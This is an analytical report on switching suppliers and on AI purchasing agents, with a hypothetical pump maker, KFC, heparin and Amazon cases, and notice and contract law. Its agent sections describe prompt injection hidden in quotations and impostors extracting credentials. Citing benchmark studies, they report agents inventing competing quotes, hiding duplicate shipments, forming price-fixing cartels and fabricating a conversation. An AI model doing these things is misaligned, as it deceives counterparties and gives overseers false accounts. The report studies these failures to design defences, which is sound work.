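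Analysts at the bank Stifel estimated that KFC was losing more than $2 million in sales a day at the worst point, according to Jasper (2018), in *KFC Strips DHL of Some Chicken Deliveries After U.K. Snags*. KFC's UK sales fell 9% in the quarter, according to Meat+Poultry. KFC's owner, Yum! Brands, expected the episode to take about 2% off the chain's worldwide profit growth for the year.

The companies never published a full explanation. A KFC spokesman told Poultry News that start-up problems, including IT problems, had spread through a system that delivers hundreds of items to 900 restaurants. The GMB union blamed a shortage of trained drivers and a chaotic warehouse. It had reason to be critical, because Bidvest had closed a depot with the loss of 255 jobs. But the local council confirmed to Verdict Foodservice that the depot DHL was using had not been registered, as the union had also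 said.

Many commentators blamed the move from Bidvest's five or six depots to a single one in Rugby. Richard Wilding, a professor of supply chain strategy, disagreed in Manufacturing Management's *In a flap*, arguing that one warehouse can work with enough vehicles or better information. He said the danger was that several new partners were running a new system together for the first time.

Much of this was visible before the switch. KFC knew that it was moving to one depot and that DHL and QSL would be running a new British network together. It also knew that its chicken had only five days of shelf life on the day of the order, according to The Grocer, so it couldn't build up a safety stock as the pump maker can with seals. Anyone could have checked the depot's registration, and the union says it warned KFC beforehand. But nobody could tell from a bid how well the warehouse would work on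 its first morning. Rozemeijer and Wynstra conclude that KFC had analysed and prepared the change extensively, and that the change failed in daily operations.

A better comparison of the bids, whether by a person or an AI, would therefore probably not have prevented the failure, but a trial might have. Retail Week asked at the time whether DHL and QSL could have started alongside Bidvest. If they had started with 50 restaurants, the same problems would have closed at most 50. KFC divided the country between the old and new distributors three weeks later, which suggests that it could have done so from the start, though perhaps at a higher price.

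### Contaminated heparin in 2007 and 2008

Heparin is a blood thinner that hospitals use in surgery and dialysis, and its active ingredient comes from pig intestines. The American company Baxter had obtained the ingredient from a Wisconsin plant owned by Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL). In 2004, Baxter applied to the FDA to use a new plant in Changzhou, China, which SPL ran with a Chinese partner. PharmTech's *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny* describes the Chinese plant as an additional source rather than a replacement. Either way, Baxter was still dealing with SPL, so purchasing software that tracks only supplier names might not have recorded the change.

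FDA should have inspected the plant but didn't. In the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *The Heparin Disaster* (2008), congressional committee staff traced the mistake to an FDA employee who had picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". FDA had inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical's plant two years earlier, so an official decided that no visit was necessary. The employee had entered the correct reference numbers for Baxter's application and SPL's plant, but the computer system did not compare them with the name. AI played no part in this case either, and a simple rule in ordinary software could have caught the error.

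Baxter had its own warnings. Its records show that it knew FDA had never inspected the plant, and the Chinese authorities listed the site as a chemical plant rather than a licensed maker of medicines. Baxter audited the plant in September 2007, three years after the application, and later accepted that the problems it had found were resolved. But when FDA inspected the plant in February 2008, it found that the plant couldn't show that its process removed impurities, had no adequate way of evaluating its own suppliers, and used unsuitable equipment.

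By then, patients were having severe allergic reactions. Someone had added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a substance that behaves like heparin in the standard tests of the time. One FDA official told the committee's staff that it cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. FDA officials believe the motive was profit, according to GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a review by the US government's auditors. Investigators never found the source, and the culprits were still unknown seven years later, according to RAPS's *Congressmen Slam FDA's Handling of Investigation*.

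The committee's staff linked at least 81 deaths to contaminated heparin. GAO reports, however, that FDA couldn't determine whether the contamination had caused any particular death, because the data were limited and many patients were already seriously ill.

An inspection in 2004 might have exposed the plant's weak control of its raw materials, which would have been reason enough to delay the change. But it could not have found a substance that entered the supply years later. Staying with the Wisconsin plant might not have protected patients either. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that the adulteration probably happened among the workshops and traders that process pig intestines, before the material reached Changzhou. According to the committee's staff, such firms also shipped crude heparin to Wisconsin, and contaminated material from about 12 Chinese sources reached manufacturers in 11 countries.

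The equivalent question for the pump maker is where Supplier B gets its rubber. A bench test can only detect the faults its designers thought of, and a fraudulent supplier will try to pass it. An AI that reads Supplier B's certificates and test reports has the same limitation, because a clean report looks the same whether the material is good or adulterated.

### What is hard to reverse

KFC could go back to Bidvest, but only in stages. On 8 March 2018, it returned up to 350 restaurants in the north, while DHL and QSL kept about 550. Bidvest took over the rest only in March 2019, more than a year after the original switch. Bidvest had closed a depot in the meantime, which may be one reason it did not take everything back at once. KFC's spokesman stressed that the two companies had parted on good terms, and a worse parting could have slowed even the first step.

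A small supplier may be less able to help. If Supplier A has filled its presses with other work, it can take the seal order back only by adding a shift or letting down a new customer, and it will charge for either. At $4.20 a seal, the pump maker would pay $20,000 a year more than it did before leaving Supplier A.

The loss of know-how is harder to notice. Supplier A's operators may know that the mould needs cleaning after every 500 seals, or that the drawing has a mistake that everyone corrects by hand. Nobody writes these details down until there is a reason to. When those operators move to other work, Supplier A may have to qualify again for a seal it made for years. The pump maker's own buyers and engineers also forget these details.

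Lost trust is the hardest loss to measure. The supplier made the Saturday visits to repair a leaking pump as a favour to a good customer. If that customer leaves over $0.40 a seal and later returns, the supplier may not offer the visits again, and it may ask for a longer contract or payment in advance.

Most of these losses begin when the pump maker leaves Supplier A, not when it chooses Supplier B. Until then, it can abandon the switch and lose little more than the $35,000. Keeping 20,000 of the seals with Supplier A for the first year would cost another $13,000, as in the earlier two-supplier plan, and reduce the three-year gain from $55,000 to $42,000. But if Supplier B's seals started to leak, the mould, the operators and the relationship with Supplier A would still be in place.

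### The cost of switching too slowly

Waiting too long to change suppliers can cost just as much. In March 2000, a brief fire damaged a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque that supplied both Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia pressed Philips for capacity at other plants and moved part of its business to other chip makers within weeks. Ericsson reacted later, had no other supplier for some of the chips, and put its lost sales at about $400 million.

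The pump maker could end up in Ericsson's position. Suppose a fire at Supplier A leaves it with four weeks of seals, and qualifying Supplier B takes 20 weeks. Production stops for 16 weeks. If each idle week costs $50,000, the fire costs $800,000, which is more than the $600,000 defect. The pump maker could have avoided most of this loss by spending the $35,000 to qualify Supplier B beforehand, without moving its regular orders. Over three years, that preparation pays for itself if the chance of such a fire is above roughly 1.5% a year. The earlier calculation left out this benefit because it treated Supplier A as free of risk.

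Tariffs work more gradually. A 25% tariff on Supplier A's seals would raise their price to $5.00 if the pump maker bore all of it. Switching to Supplier B would then save $140,000 a year instead of $40,000, for an average net gain of $75,000 in the first year. Each week of delay would cost about $2,700. But governments also withdraw tariffs, and if this one lasted only three months, a 20-week switch would come too late to avoid any of it. The pump maker would have paid for the qualification and taken on the risk of a defect to save only $40,000 a year. Sanctions leave less choice, because the pump maker may have to stop buying from Supplier A even if it has no other source.

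In medicine, the rules that prevent harmful supplier changes also delay useful ones. A manager at the drug company Merck said in an older PharmTech article, *Making Manufacturing Modernization Easier*, that getting a manufacturing change approved worldwide can take more than five years. The heparin case shows the danger of having too few sources. According to GAO, FDA helped companies recall the contaminated products once it had determined that a recall would not cause a shortage. Without enough good heparin from other sources, doctors would have had to choose between using a suspect drug and going without it.

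The American rule gives medicine makers two ways to move faster. They can ask FDA to speed up its review if a delay would cause extraordinary hardship or if public health requires it. They can also agree on the tests with FDA in advance, and a change that later passes those tests may need a less demanding procedure. Like the pump maker's early qualification of Supplier B, agreeing on tests in advance lets a company do the slow work before a change becomes urgent.

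Few companies publish how long they take to respond. HFS Research's *The supply chain AI debate is over* (2026) reports on discussions with more than 30 senior managers, some of whom said it took roughly six weeks to build a response to a tariff into their systems. The six weeks is their estimate, not a measurement, and it doesn't include the time to qualify a new supplier. For the pump maker, six weeks at the higher price would cost about $16,000.

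HFS Research also describes a carmaker that used AI agents to cut a process from 21 days to three hours. The agents detected a cluster of faulty seat heaters, stopped the affected cars, ordered the repairs and adjusted stocks among the carmaker's partners. However, the carmaker was responding to a product fault and did not change suppliers. HFS Research wrote the article with Genpact, which sells such services.

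Few public accounts describe AI proposing or making a real supplier switch. The change of rice supplier in *Flowr* was a sample order, and Zhang's electronics manufacturer is hypothetical. The managers who spoke to HFS Research could name only a few purchasing and logistics tasks that ran without a person, including matching invoices and choosing carriers. A company can try a new carrier on one load and go back the next day, so this is the kind of switch where speed is most useful and a mistake does the least harm. HFS Research lists requalifying suppliers only as something companies could automate next.

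AI could still shorten the office work in a more difficult switch. It can search for candidates, read certificates, compare drawings and prepare the documents for a regulator. If this work takes six of the pump maker's 20 weeks and AI does it in one, the switch takes 15 weeks. The other 14 weeks are spent making a mould, ageing rubber on a test bench and running trial batches, which a faster agent doesn't shorten. After a fire at Supplier A, the pump maker would still be idle for 11 weeks, down from 16.

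## How purchasing agents are misled and how they misbehave

An AI agent looking for a new supplier reads websites, quotations and emails from strangers, some of whom may try to deceive it. An agent can also misbehave without being deceived, for example by inventing a competing quote to get a better price. These problems need separate defences, because keeping fraudsters out doesn't stop an agent from lying to an honest supplier.

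### How a document can steer an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow the company's instructions and to treat a quotation only as information, but nothing in the text enforces the difference. A dishonest supplier can therefore add a passage to its quotation that looks like an instruction from the buyer's company. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The passage may be in white type on a white page, so a human buyer who opens the file won't see it. Websites and emails can also carry hidden text.

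The damage from a misleading quotation depends on what the agent can do. If the agent only recommends suppliers, the firm gets a bad recommendation, which a later check can still stop. An agent that pays invoices from fixed records never reads the quotation. The most exposed agent can both read text from outside the firm and commit money, because that text can then lead directly to a payment.

Attackers can also mislead an agent by impersonating someone, without using hidden text. *資安風險！ AI代理網購 誤入詐騙陷阱*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes a test by the security firm Varonis in which attackers posed as the head of a company and asked an AI agent for access details. The agent didn't verify the sender and forwarded database passwords and keys to an outside mailbox. An agent that fails to make this check might well accept a new bank account number for Supplier A from an impostor.

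### False suppliers and changed bank details

A fraudster can pose as a new supplier by copying a real company's website under a slightly different address. Hayes, summarising a CBS MoneyWatch investigation in *AI Shopping Bots Are Falling for AI-Built Scam Stores*, reports that this takes minutes with AI. The AI search tool Perplexity identified a counterfeit shop as the official site of the clothing brand Stussy. By mid-November, the data company Spokeo had found 65 shops that imitated 60 major brands.

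Suppose a fraudster copies Supplier B's website, offers the pump maker 10,000 seals at $3.20 each, and asks for half the money in advance. If the purchasing agent accepts, the pump maker loses $16,000 before the first delivery is due. The usual qualification steps would expose this fraud, since there is no factory to audit. Fake suppliers are therefore more dangerous in tail spend, where a company may buy from a new firm after little more than a search.

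In the other common fraud, someone impersonates an existing supplier and asks the buyer to pay future invoices into a different account. The goods are real and the amount is right, so software that matches the invoice with the order and the receipt finds nothing wrong. The pump maker pays Supplier A about $8,000 a week. If Supplier A takes four weeks to ask about the missing payments, $32,000 will have gone to the fraudster, and the pump maker will probably still owe it to Supplier A.

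OnlyCFO's *How I'd Use AI to Commit Fraud*, a newsletter article for finance managers, describes a fraud attempt that almost succeeded. The request appeared to come from a bookkeeping firm that handled a supplier's invoices. It included a bank letter and an email history with the supplier's approval, copied in two people at the supplier, and offered a phone number for verification. The firm had a professional website. A careful employee who called the number would still have been relying on contact details supplied by the sender.

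A typical case of supplier impersonation costs an American company $133,000, according to Bug's Croatian article *Prijevare uz korištenje AI-ja tvrtke koštaju milijune*. Companies reported an average of nine successful cases and 13 attempts a year. Before AI agents existed, Google and Facebook lost more than $120 million to a man who posed as their hardware supplier, Quanta Computer. AI makes the emails easier to write, and PYMNTS's *AI Fights Back* reports that AI-written messages impersonating suppliers are now the most common AI fraud tactic companies encounter.

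In November 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment over an alleged fraud of about $129 million against companies around the world, according to PJ Media's *The Boss Was Fake. So Was the Lawyer* (2026). The accused allegedly used AI to imitate executives' voices and images. A fake executive told an employee about a confidential deal, then a fake lawyer confirmed it and gave the payment instructions. The alleged victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food business. The three accused are awaiting possible extradition, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

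This fraud deceived employees rather than AI agents. In most reported cases where AI led a buyer to a fake seller, the buyer was a consumer. 聯合新聞網 reports, for example, that British shoppers lost their money and bank details after ordering through a page their AI agent had supplied. Companies may be reluctant to disclose such losses, so the lack of corporate examples is only weak evidence that purchasing agents are safe.

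### Choosing among sellers in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market built to study how agents choose among sellers, including dishonest ones. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that served two particular dishes and had parking. It searched a directory, exchanged messages with restaurants, received offers and paid for one.

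The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price paid. The value was twice the average price if the purchase met every requirement, and zero otherwise. For a meal that costs $10 on average, an agent that paid $9 at a suitable restaurant scored $11, while one that paid $9 at a restaurant without the required parking scored −$9.

When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did worse but still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored parking and other amenities. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote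 to only a few businesses, however many they were shown. A purchasing agent may therefore do better with a short list of approved suppliers than by searching the whole internet.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the least affected, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. Taking the first offer did no harm if the offers were equally good, but an agent that accepts before the others arrive can't compare them. The order of offers in a list had a separate effect, which was small for the stronger models here. A company can avoid the bias towards the first offer by setting a deadline for quotes and having ordinary software hold them all until then, so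 that a supplier gains nothing by using an agent that replies in seconds.

Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by having some businesses add misleading text to their descriptions. The text included invented awards and certificates, invented customer praise, frightening claims about competitors, and two forms of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also held up well, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to several tactics, and the injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

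These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist the same tactics better. But the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the text until something works. If each attempt independently has a one in 200 chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that resists an attacker's instructions may still accept a well-made false certificate, so someone has to check the certificate number with the issuing body.

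### Poor deals and improper contracts in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a Claude agent with help from Andon Labs. Anthropic reported that in the first phase the agent used web search well to find sellers of unusual products. But employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. It also made up a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. A purchasing agent that made the same mistake could plan production around a delivery nobody had promised.

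In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed the agent's tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of its most effective changes.

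An AI manager helped much less. Anthropic had a second agent approve financial decisions, and discounts fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which lost all the revenue from a sale. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing its weaknesses. If the pump maker wants to check an agent's decisions, it should probably use an agent that runs on a different model or, where possible, a fixed rule.

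The agents also nearly entered an illegal contract. An employee suggested buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price agreed now. The AI manager proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound and later settling the difference from the market price. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, but neither agent noticed until another employee told them. A spending limit would probably not have helped, because the contract was worth only $260. Walmart had a better safeguard in its negotiation pilot, where lawyers checked the script and the resulting contract in advance.

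The agent was also easy to deceive about authority. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. The agent accepted this and then announced that a staff member had become the actual head of the business. The people running the experiment had to reverse the decision. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training models to be helpful, which can make an agent too accommodating in business.

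*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment has since grown into AI-run shops and cafes. Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop in April 2026 with an agent in charge and a budget of $100,000. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money, although its employees were satisfied.

### False quotes and price fixing in Vending-Bench

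Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending-machine business with dishonest suppliers, has also shown how agents treat honest suppliers. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with the account of Claude Opus 5 in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

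| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers | Price fixing with competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None found |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or if its written reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The competing supplier matched that price, which the current supplier had refused to offer. GPT-6 Sol also invented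 a competing quote, and it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

The pump maker's agent could likewise tell Supplier A that Supplier B had quoted $3.40, when the real quote was $3.60. If Supplier A then cut its price from $4.00 to $3.80, the pump maker would save $20,000 a year. The purchasing report would show only the saving. Supplier A might later learn the truth and stop believing the agent.

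The models also exploited suppliers' mistakes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra told no lies and still earned the most.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5, the newest Opus model, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Knowing a rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as illegal but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

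In these games, the agents fixed the prices they charged customers. The pump maker could be overcharged in the same way if its suppliers used such agents. If the agents of Supplier A and Supplier B agreed on $4.20 a seal, the pump maker would pay $60,000 a year more than at Supplier B's original quote. Its own agent might also agree with another pump maker's agent to hold down the prices both companies pay.

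A purchasing agent can misbehave less than earlier models and still lose more money to fraud. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier models and showed none of their other deceptive behaviour. But it sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on an overpriced membership. Opus 4.8 did better overall at a lower reasoning setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and lost information.

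GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 earned more than the models they replaced, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Some models have dropped particular kinds of misconduct, but honesty has not improved steadily. For example, GPT-6 Sol lied where GPT-5.5 had quoted real prices.

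The simulation probably encourages misconduct to some extent. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts, and some models recognise that the suppliers aren't real. In the test of Opus 5, according to TechRepublic, messages to management received only an automatic reply that the report might or might not lead to action. A company that forbids false claims and responds to its agent's reports could see better behaviour. In another experiment mentioned by TechRepublic, an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. But a purchasing agent whose only stated goal is to maximise savings would be in much the same position as the agent running the vending machine.

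### Which defence stops which failure

No single defence covers all of these failures, and each leaves something out.

| Failure | Defence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| False supplier | Payments only to suppliers in a verified record | A real supplier that lies about its goods |
| Changed bank details | Confirmation through a contact already on file | A dishonest employee at the supplier |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Separate agents for reading and paying | False facts in the expected format |
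| Unusually large payments | Spending limits outside the model | A normal payment to the wrong account |
| Invented competing quotes | Comparison of outgoing messages with real quotes | Misleading claims without a figure |
| Price fixing | No contact with competitors' agents, and regular checks of messages | Coordination through a shared supplier |

A verified record of suppliers protects a firm from false ones only if the purchasing agent can't change it. To create the record, someone checks each supplier's registration, address and bank account against independent sources. The agent may propose a new supplier, but the payment software rejects any recipient not in the record. Walmart's negotiation pilot was similarly limited to approved suppliers. This protected Walmart from false suppliers, but nobody tested the protection by trying to get one past the system.

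To confirm a change of bank details, an employee should call a number from the original contract, never one from the message requesting the change. US federal guidance recommends this kind of independent check, as PJ Media notes in its account of the impersonation case. If the pump maker has 500 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year, 25 calls of 15 minutes would take just over six hours a year. The guidance is based on fraud against people, but the check should work equally well when an AI agent receives the request, if the agent cannot skip it.

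Using separate agents to read quotations and to pay suppliers limits what hidden instructions can do. The first agent reads the quotation and fills in fixed fields, such as the price, quantity and delivery date. Ordinary code checks that each field contains the right kind of value, and the paying agent sees only those fields. The check blocks a sentence in a number field but not a false number, so a manipulated reading agent might still record Supplier B's price as $3.10. The bank account should come from the verified record, not the quotation. Bansal and colleagues did not test this separation, because the customers' agents in their market both read messages and paid.

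Anthropic kept its shop agent away from the payment interface, so a person had to check each purchase. It never ran the shop without this restriction, so the effect is unclear. It also tried two other defences. Required research improved prices, while supervision by the same model achieved little. These results come from one shop where many things changed at once, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test would give.

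Spending limits have better evidence behind them, but for panic orders rather than fraud. The caps that Long and colleagues tested in the Beer Game reduced the cost of panic orders, but the game had no fraudsters. In Vending-Bench, a $500 limit on the first payment to any new supplier would have prevented most of the loss on the $9,000 membership. Software can also check payments for signs of fraud. PYMNTS found that 57% of companies use no AI tools for this and that those with several tools report stopping more fraud, though they may also be more careful in other ways.

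An ordinary limit wouldn't protect the pump maker if a fraudster diverted payments meant for Supplier A. The earlier limit of 4,000 seals a week allows orders worth $16,000, and each diverted payment would be only $8,000. A temporary rule for new bank accounts would help more. After any change of account, the software could send one payment and block the next until Supplier A confirms, through its usual contact, that the money has arrived. If the first check had failed, the pump maker would lose $8,000 instead of $32,000.

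## What the law requires and what suppliers object to

Verified records and spending limits protect the buyer, but an honest supplier worries that the buyer's software will drop it by mistake. Suppose the pump maker's agent stops ordering from Supplier A because its recorded on-time share has fallen from 98% to 85%. Supplier A is as punctual as ever, but the pump maker's warehouse has started scanning deliveries a day late. Supplier A could prove its punctuality from its delivery receipts within an hour if someone told it why the orders had stopped and whom to call.

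### What a dropped supplier and its workers lose

Supplier A makes the seals to the pump maker's drawing, so it can't sell them to anyone else. If it has eight weeks of seals finished or in production and has spent $3 on each, it loses $48,000 when the pump maker stops ordering without notice. Eight weeks' notice would avoid this loss. It would cost the pump maker little, because Supplier B's deliveries would rise in stages anyway.

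The lost income lasts longer. If the pump maker accounts for a fifth of Supplier A's sales and four of the supplier's 20 workers make these seals, those four may lose hours or their jobs. They have no contract with the pump maker and normally no claim against it. Workers at Bidvest likewise lost their jobs because KFC changed distributors.

A human buyer can also drop a supplier without giving a reason, but one wrong software setting can stop orders to thousands of suppliers at once, and the employee who answers their calls may not know why. Asking the AI agent helps only partly, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the decision. A log of the figures and thresholds the agent used would be better evidence.

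### Amazon's halt of orders in 2019

On Monday, 4 March 2019, many wholesale suppliers didn't receive their usual weekly orders from Amazon. Digiday's *Seeking more control over brands, Amazon pulls the plug on thousands* reported that tens of thousands were affected, citing agencies that work with such suppliers. Experts cited by Digital Commerce 360 thought the number was in the thousands. The affected firms typically did no more than $10 million of business a year with Amazon and had no assigned manager there.

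Suppliers who asked Amazon for a reason got little help. Digiday reports that an automated message cited a technical glitch. *Vendors deal with the fallout of Amazon's purge* (Modern Retail, 2019) reports that Amazon sent conflicting messages. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that a supplier who had sold to Amazon for five years got a canned reply that didn't explain his status.

Amazon resumed many orders the following weekend and others within weeks. It suggested the pause was part of a campaign against counterfeits. But by May it was planning a larger, permanent cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon expanding online marketplace as it purges wholesale suppliers, sources say* (2019). Three people familiar with the plan said thousands of mostly smaller suppliers would lose their bulk orders so that Amazon could cut costs and focus on major brands such as Sony and Lego.

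Amazon automated some of its replies, but none of these reports shows that software chose which suppliers to drop. Transport Topics' *Amazon Purges Suppliers in Push to Boost E-Commerce Profits* (2019) describes the halt as part of a strategy to move suppliers to a self-service system that needs no input from Amazon's managers. So people probably made the decision, and the case is better evidence of what happens when suppliers can't reach a person than of what AI does.

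The harm depends heavily on timing, because many suppliers commit to their own manufacturers months ahead. Fortune (2025) describes a supplier that had sold Chinese-made beach chairs to Amazon for more than a decade. Amazon cancelled some of its orders by email, saying it had placed them "in error". The factory had already made the chairs for one $500,000 order, so the supplier had to pay for them and look for other buyers. Nothing shows that software made this decision either.

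### Whether fixed rules are fairer

Buyers can reply that consistent rules are fairer than a purchasing employee's habits. An employee who has known Supplier A's salesperson for ten years may forgive late deliveries that would lead them to drop a new supplier. A rule that triggers a review whenever fewer than 95% of deliveries arrive on time treats both suppliers alike, and the pump maker can tell suppliers about it in advance.

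Consistency is a good argument for ordinary code, but a weaker one for a language model, which may favour the first quote or a familiar name and may give a different answer after an update. Consistency also doesn't help a supplier whose data is wrong. A fixed rule would still have dropped Supplier A over the late scans, even though the supplier wasn't really late.

A rule applied to correct data can still be unfair if it ignores differences between suppliers. The *GCA report of investigation into Co-operative Group Limited*, by Britain's regulator for grocery suppliers, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, examines how the retailer Co-op dropped suppliers between January 2016 and March 2018. Co-op gave some suppliers no notice and others a short, fixed period. Mills & Reeve's *GCA investigation of Co-op de-listing of suppliers* reports that the notice wasn't reasonable because Co-op often applied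 standard periods without considering the particular product or supplier. Software that gave every supplier four weeks' notice would repeat this mistake, because four weeks might be plenty for a company that makes 2% of its sales to one retailer, but not for one that makes 60% there and has a warehouse full of printed packaging.

### Who must honour an agent's order

If the pump maker's agent orders seals from Supplier A, the pump maker normally has to pay for them, even if nobody at the company saw the order. In the United States, under the E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*), a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party concerned. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the definition of an electronic agent broad enough to cover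 modern AI agents. But this provision doesn't define when an action is attributable, so courts have to rely on other law for that.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. Under Vermont's version, published on Vermont Statutes Online, two software agents can make a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

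The Vermont act also has a rule for errors, but it covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. A company whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. That law mainly helps when the other side had reason to notice that something was wrong.

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide to each article. Under the Model Law, a contract made by an automated system isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to decide whose action it is. An unexpected result doesn't change whose action it is. A company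 also can't excuse a breach of the law by blaming its software.

The guide treats automated systems as tools without a will of their own. To identify the user, a court can consider who controls the system's settings and who benefits from the action. The pump maker would probably meet both tests even if another firm ran the software. The pump maker might then have a claim against that firm, but the Model Law leaves such claims to other law.

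An optional article prevents the supplier from relying on an agent's action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it.

Suppose the agent orders 20,000 seals for $80,000 from Supplier A, which has shipped about 2,000 a week for years. Supplier A should probably ask before sending ten times as many, so the article could help the pump maker. Supplier A could still argue that the pump maker should have expected such an order, since AI agents are known to place extreme ones. The article would hardly help if the agent placed an ordinary order for 2,000 seals with Supplier B when it should have stayed with Supplier A, because nothing about that order would look odd to Supplier B.

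Zhang gives a hypothetical case between these two. An automated system buys during a price spike, within its programmed limits, and the invoices differ from the expected costs by 12%. The supplier insists the order was valid, while the purchasing team denies the system had authority to pay so much. Under the rules above, the supplier has the better argument, because a 12% difference during a price spike isn't an obvious error. But it may have to wait for payment while the two sides argue, and Zhang points out that small suppliers are least able to absorb such delays.

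The Model Law has force only in countries that enact it. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of its texts, issued on 1 September, has no column for the Model Law, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted it.

Companies can settle much of this in their own contracts. The pump maker's limit of 4,000 seals a week restricts its agent, but Supplier A may not know about it. A clause could provide that any larger order takes effect only when a named buyer confirms it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the Model Law doesn't override a contractual requirement for human involvement. Human approval would then be a legal duty, but one the two companies chose themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, which the European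 Law Institute has not yet approved.

A supplier may want to know whether it is dealing with a person. The drafters of the Model Law considered a duty to disclose this but left it to other laws. Revilla and Saenz recommend that companies agree on a disclosure duty anyway, covering how the AI works and how it will use each side's data.

### Notice and reasons

A company can usually stop buying from a supplier. The rules differ mainly in how much notice it must give and whether it must explain its decision.

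| Rule | Whom it protects | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Commercial Code | Firms with a continuing contract for goods | Give reasonable notice, unless the contract ends on an agreed event |
| French Commercial Code | Firms in an established business relationship | Give written notice that fits the length of the relationship; 18 months is always enough |
| EU directive on unfair trading practices | Food suppliers that are smaller than the buyer | Give enough notice before cancelling perishable goods, normally at least 30 days |
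| UK Groceries Supply Code | Direct suppliers of the largest grocery retailers | Have a genuine commercial reason, give reasonable notice and written reasons, and allow a review |

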